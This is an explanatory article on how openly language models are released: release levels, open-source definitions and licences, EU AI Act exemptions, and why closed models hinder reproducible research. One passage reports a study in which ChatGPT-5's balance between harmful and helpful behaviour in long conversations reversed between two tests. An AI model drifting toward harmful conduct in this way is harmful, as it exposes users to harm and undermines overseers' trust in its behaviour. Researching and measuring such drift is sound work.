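# Open and Closed Language Models: What Is Released, and What Outsiders Can Check

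## What a language model consists of and the ways it can be made public

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates what text is likely to follow. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. Some developers publish only a description of their model, some sell access to it over the internet, some post the model itself as a file that anyone may download, and a few also release the data and code they used to build it. People use "closed" and "open" for the two ends of this range. How much a developer releases determines whether an outsider can repeat an experiment, look for the cause of a strange answer, or establish which model wrote a text.

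### What goes into a model

Developers start with training data, a vast collection of web pages, books, computer code and other text. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a number. The architecture specifies the calculations the model performs on those numbers. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 896 sub-networks called "experts", of which 16 are active at a time, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. The training code is the software that carries out the learning.

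What a model learns is stored in its weights, the numbers that determine what the calculation does with its input. They start out random. The training code feeds in a stretch of text, computes the probability *p* that the model gave to the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have raised *p*. Training searches for weights that minimize the average of −log *p* over the training data. Developers usually state a model's size as its number of weights, or parameters. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, which were a 1.56-terabyte download at release (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), or a little over half a byte per weight. Developers also save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training.

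To run a finished model, a person needs the weights, the architecture and the tokenizer, but not the training data or training code. A developer can therefore release a complete, working model while withholding nearly everything that would explain how it was made.

After this first round of training, a model can continue text but makes a poor assistant. Developers therefore train it further on sample conversations and by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training code strengthens whatever earned a high score. This stage is called post-training, and it can change a model considerably. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot launched three months after Kimi K3, is the same model with much more post-training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find in the second *International AI Safety Report* that improvements in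 AI increasingly come from such techniques. The choice of data also matters. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed hacking data before it published the weights of K3.1 Pro, and that the company says the model's hacking skills fell.

Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on new examples, which slightly changes its weights and makes it behave differently. For example, fine-tuning on a few thousand legal memos might make a model write like a lawyer. The person doing it needs either the weights or a service that fine-tunes the model on its own machines.

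Distillation does not require access to the original model's weights. A developer sends many prompts to a strong model, saves the answers, and trains another model to produce similar ones. The second model picks up some of the first one's abilities and habits, although its weights and even its architecture may be entirely different. Some of a closed model's behaviour can therefore appear in weights that a competitor publishes. OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

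### What a user of a chat service reaches

A question typed into a chat website reaches the model through several layers of other software. The operator puts hidden instructions (a "system prompt") in front of the question. One filter may check the question before the model sees it, and another may check the answer before the user does. The model may call on tools such as a search engine. Some services also have fallbacks, which send certain requests to a second model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) warns in a chart note that the scores of two closed models, Fable 5 and Sol, are for "deployed systems with fallbacks". An operator can change any of these layers at any time, which will change the answers even though the weights stay the same.

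Developers sell programmers access to a model through an API, an interface that lets one program send text to another. An API usually has fewer layers between the user and the model than a chat website does, but the model still runs on somebody else's computers.

A language model's safety and performance can depend on more than its weights, as Meta's Muse Spark models show. Before Meta published a downloadable version in October 2026, it gave the model extra safety training because the model would have to resist misuse "without system guardrails", as PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) explains. Some of the hosted model's protection had evidently come from the service around it. Meta also trained Muse Spark 1.2 together with its programming tool, Muse Code, so that the model would perform best there, according to the announcement quoted in Willison's *Introducing Muse Code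 and Muse Spark 1.2* (2026). A researcher who tests the model in another tool may well get a lower score.

### The ladder of status

The idea that release comes in degrees goes back to Irene Solaiman's 2023 paper *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, which proposes replacing the choice between "open" and "closed" with a six-level scale: fully closed, staged release, hosted access (through a website or app), API access, downloadable, and fully open. The paper also sorts what a developer may release into three groups: the model itself, components that help others assess its risks (such as documentation of the data), and components that help others rebuild it (such as training code).

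Staged release differs in kind from the other five of Solaiman's six levels because it describes how access changes over time, and a model released this way ends up on one of the other levels. Solaiman therefore classified each model by how its developer first released it, and noted that OpenAI's GPT-2 would count as downloadable by 2023. Four levels are enough to describe what people can do with a model today, as long as the classification is dated.

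| Status | What the public gets | Example in late 2026 | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased (described only) | A paper, an announcement or sample outputs | The stronger models that Meta says it is developing | Read the description and study whatever outputs the developer chose to show |
| Closed | A service on the computers of the developer or a licensed host | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Send prompts and keep the answers; on some services, order a fine-tuned version |
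| Open-weight | The weights as a download, under a licence | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | Run the model privately, keep an unchanging copy, examine its inner workings, fine-tune it |
| Fully open | Weights, training data and training code | Olmicro (Ai2) | All of the above, and also search the training data and repeat the training with changes |

The top row has little detail because the models in it have not been released. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, as saying that the company has "more powerful models that are in development", which tells outsiders little beyond the fact that they exist. Solaiman's example was Gopher, a language model that DeepMind described in a paper but did not release. She points out that developers can choose which outputs to show, so readers learn little about how such a system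 usually behaves.

The operator of a closed model can monitor, limit and block its users. Once a model's weights are public, its developer can do none of this, and Solaiman notes that users can also weaken or remove the safety controls. Users can also convert the model to other formats. On the day Meta released Muse Spark for download, a separate company, Unsloth, posted a version for desktop software as *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*. Some of these conversions round the weights to save memory, so two people who say they "ran Muse Spark Open" may have used slightly different weights.

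Permission to download a model is also of little use without a computer that can run it. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) recommends two linked Apple desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. A university department could afford these, but most students could not. Kimi K3, at 1.56 terabytes, would not fit in their combined memory.

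The lowest row is not sharply defined. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, mentions NVIDIA's Nemotron models, for which the company publishes much but not all of the training data. Many people also call anything they can download "open source", although the formal Open Source AI Definition requires more than weights. Olmicro clearly belongs in this row. According to *Introducing Olmicro*, Ai2, a research institute in Seattle, published the five models on 30 November 2026 with their training code and intermediate checkpoints. oaoage's Japanese news item *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026) confirms that Ai2 also released the training data, and puts the number of checkpoints at 1,707.

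Which models lead each class depends partly on the measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337, a level that closed models had reached about three months earlier, and Amazon's Ergo led the American open-weight models with 323. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 professional tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first. On Arena, where people vote between anonymous answers, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led in late November and Fable 5.2 came seventh (IT之家, *AI大模型周榜*, 2026). Arena voters also ranked the older Kimi K3 above K3.1 Pro. A closed model came first in all three rankings. Arena votes measure what people like, which may explain some of the differences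 between the rankings.

Fully open models are smaller than models such as Kimi K3. Ai2 built the Olmicro series for research, and its largest model has 2.7 billion parameters, about a thousandth as many as Kimi K3. Lambert's list of important fully open models ends with Olmo 3, a larger reasoning model that Ai2 published in November 2025.

### One model, several release dates

Meta launched the first Muse Spark in April 2026 as a closed model. People could use it in Meta's app, and selected partners would get a private preview of the API (Fortune, 2026). Meta said only that it hoped to open later versions. On 5 August it released Muse Spark 1.2, which programmers could use immediately through Meta's API, according to *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code* (van Weelie, 2026). Five days later, Meta announced that it planned to publish this version's weights (Fortune, 2026). It began offering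 Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September, before it had published those weights. It released the 1.2 weights on 15 October under the name Muse Spark Open.

By the end of August, Meta had released Muse Spark 1.2 as a service, but not the weights it had promised. The weights that people downloaded in October had been through extra safety training, so they differed slightly from the ones used in the service in August. Someone who counted the model's refusals through the API in August and repeated the count on the downloaded file would be comparing two slightly different models.

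News headlines add to the confusion by using "releases" both for offering a model as a service and for publishing its weights. Constantin's article of 23 October 2026, headlined "Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro", described the model as open-weight. Moonshot offered the model as a service that day, but Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it was "not yet open weights". Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and TechNode reported this the next day under the headline *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Both headlines are accurate, but a reader who saw only the first could easily believe that anyone could download the model in October. Writers can avoid this misunderstanding by stating what the developer released and when.

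### From research objects to products and back

Language models began as research, and researchers shared them like other results. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, names Google's BERT among the early open models, and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, among the early open data. Solaiman's survey of the years 2018 to 2022 dates the shift away from openness to 2019, when OpenAI published GPT-2 in stages. OpenAI then offered its successor, GPT-3, only through an API. After that, large companies mostly kept their strongest models closed, while models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to stay open. Groups dedicated to openness tried to keep up. The collective EleutherAI published models with their training data, and in 2022 more than a thousand researchers in the BigScience project built BLOOM, a large multilingual model, in public.

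Lambert's timeline of open-weight models starts in February 2023 with Meta's LLaMA. Llama 2 followed that July, and models from the French company Mistral in the autumn. For almost two years the best-known open-weight models were Western. Then, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers, and the release drew attention around the world. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely too sweeping, but they are contrasting R1 with two Chinese models of summer 2026, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which they judge capable of many of the programming jobs for which customers had been paying Anthropic.

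All four of the 2026 models on Lambert's timeline are Chinese. Meta, whose LLaMA began the period, sold access to a closed flagship model in the spring and summer of 2026. It did not release the weights of a top model again until October, with Muse Spark Open. Amazon published the weights of Ergo on 1 December.

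## What counts as open source: definitions, licences and legal consequences

A model that anyone can download, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, Muse Spark Open or Ergo, is not necessarily open source. The term comes from software, where a program is open source if its developer publishes the source code, the text that programmers write and edit, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and pass on the program. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit, decides which licences qualify. This definition is hard to apply to models, because nobody writes the weights and hardly anybody edits them by hand. According to the Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, nobody had a clear answer when it asked what a person would need in order to change an AI system. The Initiative consulted developers and researchers, and in October 2024 it published the Open Source AI Definition 1.0.

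### The Open Source AI Definition, part by part

The Definition begins with four freedoms, which come from the older Free Software Definition. The developer must let anyone:

- use the system for any purpose without asking permission;
- study how it works and inspect its components;
- modify it for any purpose;
- share it, changed or unchanged, for any purpose.

The Definition also requires the "preferred form" for making modifications, which means the materials that somebody who wanted to change the system would choose to work from. Without them, permission to change the system is of little use. For a machine-learning system, these materials are data information, code and parameters.

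Data information must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". The developer must fully describe all the training data, including where it came from and how it was selected, labelled and filtered. The developer must also list all the data that is publicly available or that third parties supply or sell, and explain where to get it. The standard does not require an identical system, since even a model's own developers find it hard to repeat a training run exactly.

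The code requirement covers everything used to train and run the system: the software that processed the data, the training code with its settings, the tests, the tokenizer and the architecture. All of it must carry a licence that the Initiative has approved. The parameters, which include the weights, need only "OSI-approved terms". The Initiative chose "terms" over "licence" because courts have not settled whether copyright covers weights. The text gives mid-training checkpoints as an example of what a developer might include.

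The Definition applies the same requirements to a complete system, a model or weights alone, so weights described as "open source" must come with the data information and the training code. Weights released without these can still be called "open weights".

### Why the Definition does not always require the data

The Initiative wanted open source AI to exist in fields where developers may train on data but may not pass it on. Medical records are its main example. Copyright law in some countries permits training on a text but not redistributing it, and a work in the public domain in one country may be under copyright in another. The Initiative therefore sorts training data into four classes:

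- **Open data**, which anyone may copy and redistribute. The developer must share it.
- **Public data**, which others can inspect for as long as it stays online. The developer must state where to find it.
- **Obtainable data**, which others can get from a third party, perhaps for a fee. The developer must again state where.
- **Unshareable data**, such as personal records. The developer must describe it so well that, for example, a hospital could assemble a dataset of the same structure from its own patients.

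The Initiative's answers say that the first class, open data, "must be shared", while the Definition itself requires only a description and a list of sources. A developer who trained on freely redistributable text and listed the web addresses, but posted no copy, would satisfy the wording of the Definition, but the data would be lost if the websites later disappeared.

### Objections from both sides

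Many free-software advocates think the Definition is too weak because it allows a project to be called "open source" without releasing the training data that outsiders would need to replicate it. *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* (2026), by the analyst firm RedMonk, calls this complaint legitimate. The Free Software Foundation, quoted in an OSPO Alliance presentation on the Definition (2025), would call an application "nonfree" as a whole if its training data has to stay private, as with personal medical data, but accepts that using it could be "ethically excusable". Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy does not yet know whether public training sets are the only way to respect users' rights, and he expects a good answer to take at least a decade.

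The Initiative replies that training data is not source code. Programmers change the Linux kernel by editing its source code and rebuilding it, whereas people who want to change a model usually start from the weights. During the consultation, volunteers judged the training and data-processing code more important for this purpose than the data. The Initiative adds that its definition of open source software never required that anyone be able to rebuild a program exactly, and that other organisations are free to demand more. The Digital Public Goods Alliance's AI standard, for example, requires all the data (Baker, 2026, *Europe and Open Source AI*). The Initiative thinks that requiring the data in every case would confine open source AI to a tiny niche.

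This answer is good on the freedom to modify but weaker on the freedom to study. The Initiative accepts that training data is important for studying these systems, and a researcher checking whether a model was trained on a test question needs the text. The medical example is also less relevant to general-purpose language models, which developers train largely on web pages and books. Copyright is the main obstacle to releasing that data, but Ai2 has shown with its Olmo models that a developer can publish it anyway, at least at moderate size.

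Other critics find the Definition too strict. The OSPO Alliance's presentation gives their two main arguments: none of the top commercial releases meets the Definition, and people have built thousands of variants of Meta's Llama models without Meta's training code. The variants show that weights are enough for fine-tuning, but an outsider would need more than weights to remove a questionable dataset and train again, which is the Initiative's own example of a change outsiders should be able to make. Marcus makes the same distinction in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, saying that people can adapt an open-weight model but cannot rebuild it. Few people can afford to retrain a large model, so the stricter standard mainly benefits research groups and competing developers.

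RedMonk objects to having a yes-or-no definition. It argues that purists will not accept one that lets developers withhold data, while pragmatists insist on one that accounts for the size of the datasets and the complicated rights in them. RedMonk also finds that hardly anyone has adopted the Definition after two years. The Open Source Initiative has itself reopened the discussion. Its *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) announces a series of gatherings on the Definition's future, the first of which has already taken place.

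### Scales instead of a single line

The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework sorts releases into three cumulative classes, based on 17 components from across the development process. "Open Model" requires the weights, the architecture and basic documentation, "Open Tooling" adds the code for training and testing, and "Open Science" adds the datasets and a research paper. The Initiative took the components in its draft *Checklist to evaluate machine learning systems* from the paper that introduced the Framework, so the Definition is in effect a pass-or-fail test on much the same list.

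The European Open Source AI Index starts from academic work, including Solaiman's, and treats openness as both "gradient" and "composite": some systems are more open than others, and each can be open in some respects and closed in others. It publishes a profile of each model instead of a verdict. A profile keeps details that a class conceals. For example, in a cumulative scheme, a developer who releases all the data but no training code gets no credit for the data. But a ministry deciding which projects to fund can use a class more easily than a profile. Mark Surman's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* (Mozilla, 2026) describes a third framework, which he and many co-authors published in *Communications of the ACM*. It also assesses systems component by component, and by design sets no standard for how open a system ought to be.

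In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) approved a simpler scale with four labels. It is not binding.

| G7 label | What the developer publishes | Licence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Weights, running code, training code, all training data | Open source | OLMo (Ai2) |
| Open Source AI | The same, but with a description in place of data that the developer cannot share | Open source | A medical model trained on private patient records |
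| Open Weights AI | Weights and running code | Open source | GLM-5.3-Flash (Z.ai) |
| Weights Available AI | Weights and running code | Restricts who may use the model, where or for what | Llama 4 (Meta) |

The second label is slightly stricter than the Initiative's. The Open Source Initiative (2026), which helped to draft the G7 text, points out that it lets developers withhold data only where sharing it is legally or technically impossible. Most people use the third label, "open-weight", for any model with downloadable weights, but on the G7 scale a model with a restrictive licence is only "weights available".

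RedMonk reads the scale as quietly dropping the term "open source AI" in favour of "open weights", since no leading model reaches the top two labels. Baker, a co-founder of Mozilla, would keep both a definition and a tiered scale. She proposes that the EU fund only projects that meet the Initiative's Definition, and give more money and computing time to those that reach the higher tiers of the Model Openness Framework.

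### How licences narrow a release

The two most common open source licences for models, MIT and Apache 2.0, both come from software. The MIT licence, which is a few sentences long, lets anyone use, copy, change, distribute and sell the material, as long as copies keep the copyright notice. Apache 2.0 grants much the same rights, adds an explicit licence to the contributors' patents, and requires people to mark the files they have changed. Neither licence obliges the developer to publish anything, so a company can put weights under the MIT licence and keep its training data and code secret. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) notes that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report have a licence the Initiative has approved, but that this does not mean they meet its Definition.

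Meta wrote its own terms for Llama 4. *The Open-Weight AI War* (2026) summarises them:

- Companies with more than 700 million monthly active users need separate permission from Meta.
- Anyone who redistributes the model must include Meta's licence text.
- Products built on it, or their documentation, must display "Built with Llama".
- Anyone who uses Llama or its outputs to make and distribute a new model must begin that model's name with "Llama".

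The Definition grants use "without having to ask for permission", but Meta's terms require the largest companies to ask. Only a handful of companies have enough users for this to apply, and the naming rules are a nuisance at worst. In February 2025 the Initiative wrote that Meta's newer Llama licences still failed its test.

The licence for GLM-5.3, a 753-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Z.ai, comes closer. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, it follows the MIT text almost word for word but adds a condition for businesses that sell customers access to the model for inference (running it) or fine-tuning and give them real control over inputs, parameters or training data. If such a business and its affiliates take in more than $10 billion in any twelve consecutive months, it must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use, and Z.ai decides what the review covers. The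 clause exempts companies that build the model into a feature of their own product and those that only pass requests to someone else's servers.

In practice the clause affects the giant cloud companies and almost nobody else. noze, an Italian firm, concludes that the licence works like MIT for a European company of normal size, but that the clause formally disqualifies it as open source because one kind of use depends on Z.ai's discretion. Z.ai published a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, under the plain MIT licence. By 2 September people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times and the full model 94,403 times. Flash is less than half the size, which probably explains more of the difference than the licence does.

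### Three models against the Definition

Applying the Definition to one model of each kind shows how much depends on things other than the licence.

| Requirement | OLMo (fully open) | Llama 4 (open-weight) | Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use for any purpose without permission | Yes | No: the largest companies need Meta's consent | No: only through a service, on the operator's terms |
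| Study | Yes | In part: the weights, but not how Meta made them | No: only prompts and answers |
| Modify | Yes | In part: fine-tuning, but no materials for retraining | No |
| Share | Yes | In part: with Meta's licence and naming rules | No |
| Data information | Yes, and the data too | No | No |
| Code | Yes | No: scripts for fine-tuning, but not the training code | No |
| Parameters | Yes | Published, but on terms that the Initiative rejects | No |

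Volunteers passed OLMo in the Initiative's own trial of the Definition, along with EleutherAI's Pythia, Google's T5, and LLM360's Amber and CrystalCoder. The Initiative stresses that these results are not certificates, and it does not review individual models. Any later Olmo model would need its own check of licences and data.

Even if Meta removed the user threshold from the Llama 4 licence, the model would still fail the Definition's requirements for data information and code. In the trial, BigScience's BLOOM failed because its licence prohibits certain uses, while the Definition requires permission for any purpose. It would probably have passed with a different licence. Mistral's Mixtral has an Apache licence, which the Initiative approves, but it failed because Mistral did not publish the required materials.

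Claude meets none of these definitions of open source. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) lists it as available through an API and a chat interface but without weights. Users of such a model can also lose access if the developer or a government withdraws permission. Baker recounts that in June 2026 the US government suspended access to Anthropic's most capable models on national-security grounds, then lifted the controls within weeks.

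Two surveys from 2026 found that almost all prominent models with downloadable weights resemble Llama more than OLMo. In August, Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases, rating them point by point as "yes", "partial / gated" or "no", and found that none came with the data recipe that "the OSI definition" requires. That requirement comes from the Open Source Initiative's AI Definition of 2024, but the ten criteria printed with the result come from its older definition of open source *software*. They include free redistribution, source code, no discrimination against persons or fields of endeavour, and technology-neutral licences, and none of them mentions training data. The sixteen models' results on these criteria therefore don't test whether they are open source AI.

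Of the 68 models RedMonk surveyed in May, 28 were closed, 20 had weights under an approved open source licence, and 20 had weights under a more restrictive one. None qualified as open source AI on the G7 scale. IBM came close by documenting its training in detail, and DeepSeek by publishing some of its training code, but neither released everything. RedMonk left out OLMo and Pythia because they did not compete with the models in its sample.

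The two results describe popular models, so they do not rule out that some developers publish everything. The Drop Times' *Editor's Pick* (2026) reports a later release that may be an example. In September the Institute of Foundation Models released K2 Horizon, a family of six models, with weights, code, and either the training data or details about it.

### What the label is worth under the EU AI Act

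In the European Union, a developer whose model counts as "free and open-source" has fewer legal duties. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give documentation to companies that build products on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Articles 53(2) and 54(6) exempt open-source developers from both documentation duties and from appointing a representative. They must still have the copyright policy and publish the summary because, as the European Commission (2025) explains in its July 2025 guidelines, an open licence does not necessarily reveal much about the training data.

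For a model to qualify, its developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model. The Act does not require the training data or training code, so a model with MIT-licensed weights and a secret dataset can qualify. In this respect the Act is much easier to satisfy than the Initiative's Definition. The Commission also allows a licence to forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, which the Definition does not, as long as the restriction is proportionate and non-discriminatory.

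The Commission is stricter about monetisation. A developer loses the exemption by charging for access, by offering the model free to academics while billing companies, or by making it available only on a website that charges fees or shows paid advertisements. Requiring users' personal data for access also loses the exemption, unless the data is used only to keep the model secure. Developers may still sell optional support or a premium version alongside a free model.

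The guidelines list usage restrictions "triggered by user scale thresholds" among the terms that disqualify a licence. Their example, which the Llama licence matches, is a requirement for additional licensing above a certain number of monthly active users. GLM-5.3 is harder to classify because Z.ai could argue that its security review is a safety measure. But the review depends on a company's revenue and line of business, not on any dangerous use, and Z.ai alone decides what it involves, so it would be difficult to show the "objective, non-discriminatory criteria" that the Commission requires. The question does not arise for GLM-5.3-Flash, which has an MIT licence.

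None of this helps a model "with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. Their developers have to meet all the ordinary duties, however open the licence. They must also notify the Commission when they develop such a model and take steps to ensure its safety and security, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate multiplies 6 by the number of parameters active for each token and by the number of training tokens. A model with 50 billion active parameters, trained on 40 trillion tokens, comes to

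6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵,

just over the line. Ai2's largest Olmicro model, with 2.7 billion parameters, would need more than 600 trillion tokens to reach it.

A developer can try to persuade the Commission that a model above the threshold is not among the most advanced. Citing safeguards will not help, because the Commission holds that a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to reduce. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the category if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The exemption therefore mainly benefits developers of small and medium-sized models and does not help companies that publish the weights of frontier models.

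These duties seldom apply to people who fine-tune somebody else's model. The guidelines count them as developers only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original model, and the Commission expects few to reach that threshold at present.

The EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). It postpones the deadlines for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028 and gives the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The rules on general-purpose models remain part of the Act, as DLA Piper (2026) noted before publication. Those duties have applied since August 2025. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to a Commission notice listed in O'Brien's *Why Openness Matters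 More Than Ever* (2026). The Commission wrote its guidelines a year before the amendment, so developers who want to rely on the open-source exemption should check Articles 53 and 54 in the amended text.

### Open-washing

Critics accuse a company of "open-washing" when it advertises a model as open source but withholds much of what the term implies. Meta is the usual target. The European Open Source AI Index writes that Meta aggressively markets Llama as open source, although very little about it is open except the weights, which the Index calls "the most inscrutable component". The charge seems fair because Llama fails both the Initiative's Definition and the Commission's test for a licence, but it would be unfair to a developer who published the same files and called them "open weights".

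The open-source label brings goodwill and, in Europe, an exemption from some paperwork, so companies have reasons to apply it to models that don't qualify. Baker wants the EU to have a body such as the AI Office ensure that models meet published criteria when their developers claim the exemption. The G7 ministers name open-washing as a practice to avoid and recommend that anyone who describes a model as open state which components are available and with what restrictions.

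Even critics of loose use of the term "open source" can apply it generously. Marcus names NVIDIA's Nemotron alongside Olmo as truly open source, with "open weights, training data, and recipes", although Lambert mentions gaps in Nemotron's published data.

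## Repeating an experiment on a closed or an open-weight model

Scientists check one another's results by repeating experiments. To repeat an experiment on a language model, a second researcher needs the same model, unchanged, and whether they can get it depends largely on how the developer released it. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) work out which scientific claims a closed model can support and which require the weights. They focus on claims that extend beyond a single run, such as "This model answers 84% of medical questions correctly," which implies that the model will do about as well next week.

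They divide this research into three kinds. Model evaluation measures what a model does with given inputs. Model comparison does the same for several models and ranks or contrasts them. Model interpretability tries to explain a model's behaviour by examining how the developer built it or its internal calculations.

Michaelov and colleagues cite several recent surveys which found that researchers commonly, and in many cases increasingly, use closed models for all three. Attempts to repeat such work have gone badly. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) describes a check of 85 papers from two software conferences in 2024. For eighteen of the papers, the researchers had used OpenAI's models and shared their materials. Only five of the eighteen included enough material to run the experiment, and none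 fully reproduced the published results. The other thirteen experiments could not be run because the researchers had left things out, so closed models are only part of the problem.

### Versions that change or disappear

The name of a closed model often refers to different systems over time, so a researcher who repeats a published experiment may not be testing the same system. Michaelov and colleagues call this the versioning problem. For example, OpenAI released three versions of GPT-4o, dated May, August and November 2024. A program that requests "GPT-4o" without a date gets whichever version is the default at the time.

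In the best-known measurement, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On a test that asked whether a number was prime, performance changed by as much as 60% in three months. They also put the same questions to the same version twice, to see how much of the change might be chance. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), the two sets of answers differed only 2.8% and 7.0% of the time, so chance cannot explain the largest changes. The same paper describes a more recent case, in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under one API name that OpenAI can redirect to updated versions. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

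Many APIs let users request a version by its date, which should prevent this but may not always work. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) studied how a model that grades other AI agents influences the agents' preferences. With the August 2024 version of GPT-4o as the grader, the effect averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026. In June, eight runs with the same protocol and the same dated version all gave exactly zero. The paper concludes that OpenAI must have updated the model silently. This is one small case, and a fault in the test software could also produce exactly zero in every run.

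Outsiders find it hard to tell whether a model has changed or its answers vary by chance. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, sent identical questions to three closed models days or weeks apart. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer 98.8% of the time, Claude Haiku 4.5 97.5% and GPT-5.6-Luna 85.6%. Huang used a temperature of 1, which leaves the choice of each token partly to chance, so some disagreement was certain, and Luna's lower figure does not prove that OpenAI changed anything. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) compared the two sources of variation by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 judge other models' answers. The two versions disagreed on the order of about 5 of 45 pairs of models. When the same version repeated the test, one reversed 5% of its individual verdicts and the other 15%, so naming the exact version removes only part of the variation.

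Retiring a model is a more drastic change. OpenAI has withdrawn the original GPT-3 and both versions of GPT-3.5 used in the 2023 comparison, so nobody can repeat the research that relied on them. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that developers let users choose an exact version, keep old versions available for a reasonable time and promise to do so. As of March 2026, they knew of no developer that did all this. If a developer only keeps the old weights in its own archive, outsiders still cannot send prompts to the model.

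Open-weight models also change from one release to the next. In 40 comparisons between successive releases of open chat models, *The Moving Target* (2026) found that benchmark scores changed by 8 percentage points on average, and nearly half of the changes were for the worse. Unlike with closed models, anyone who saved the earlier release can still run it. Developers may replace or remove a download, so Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to note where and when they got the file and to keep a copy if they can.

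### Behaviour that may not come from the model

The software around a closed model can also affect a result. If a closed system does well at arithmetic, a built-in calculator may be responsible rather than the model. Michaelov and colleagues call this the credit assignment problem. Even the rule the service uses to pick each token from the model's probabilities can change the text considerably, and providers seldom disclose it.

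*Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) found signs of hidden text in API bills, which cover every token that goes into the model. The question "What is today's date?" was billed as 12 input tokens on GPT-4o but 1,247 on xAI's Grok 4.7. Grok's surplus was the same for every message, so some fixed text of more than a thousand tokens evidently came before each question. Parikh could not read this text. He had sent all his requests through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes them on to many hosts, so he also could not tell whether xAI or OpenRouter had added it.

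Bills do not show everything a model receives, either. GPT-5 and three later GPT-5 models gave the correct date although the bill covered only the question. A model cannot reliably give the date unless something supplies it, so these models must have received information that was not on the bill.

Even a short added instruction affects a model's answers. Parikh's method identifies a model from its one-word replies to requests such as "Name a sound". The method's accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points when he added "You are a helpful assistant".

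Hidden instructions can make a comparison between models unfair. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website where people compare models' answers in French. At first, the site ran open-weight models without a system prompt, while the closed models typically came with their developers' default instructions. This may have disadvantaged the open-weight models, and users who voted for a closed model may partly have been responding to its instructions. The site's operators also cannot verify that a closed model's reply comes from the model alone.

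Michaelov and colleagues see no reliable way for users to solve this problem. If the version stayed fixed, researchers could still test a closed system as a whole and compare it with other products, but they could not tell why one did better. Someone with the weights can run the model without undisclosed components around it.

### Probabilities that the service withholds

Most closed services return only text, without the probabilities that the model gave to the possible next tokens. Michaelov and colleagues call this the information restriction problem, and one of their examples shows what is lost. Marissa has forgotten her pillow on a camping trip, so she fills an old sweater with something. Leaves would work and water would not. To find out whether a model's output reflects this, a researcher can compute

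log *p*(leaves | story) − log *p*(water | story),

which is positive if the model considers "leaves" more likely. Suppose that the probabilities are 0.002 and 0.0001. The model then favours leaves by 20 to 1, but it would almost never write either word, so its text would not show the preference.

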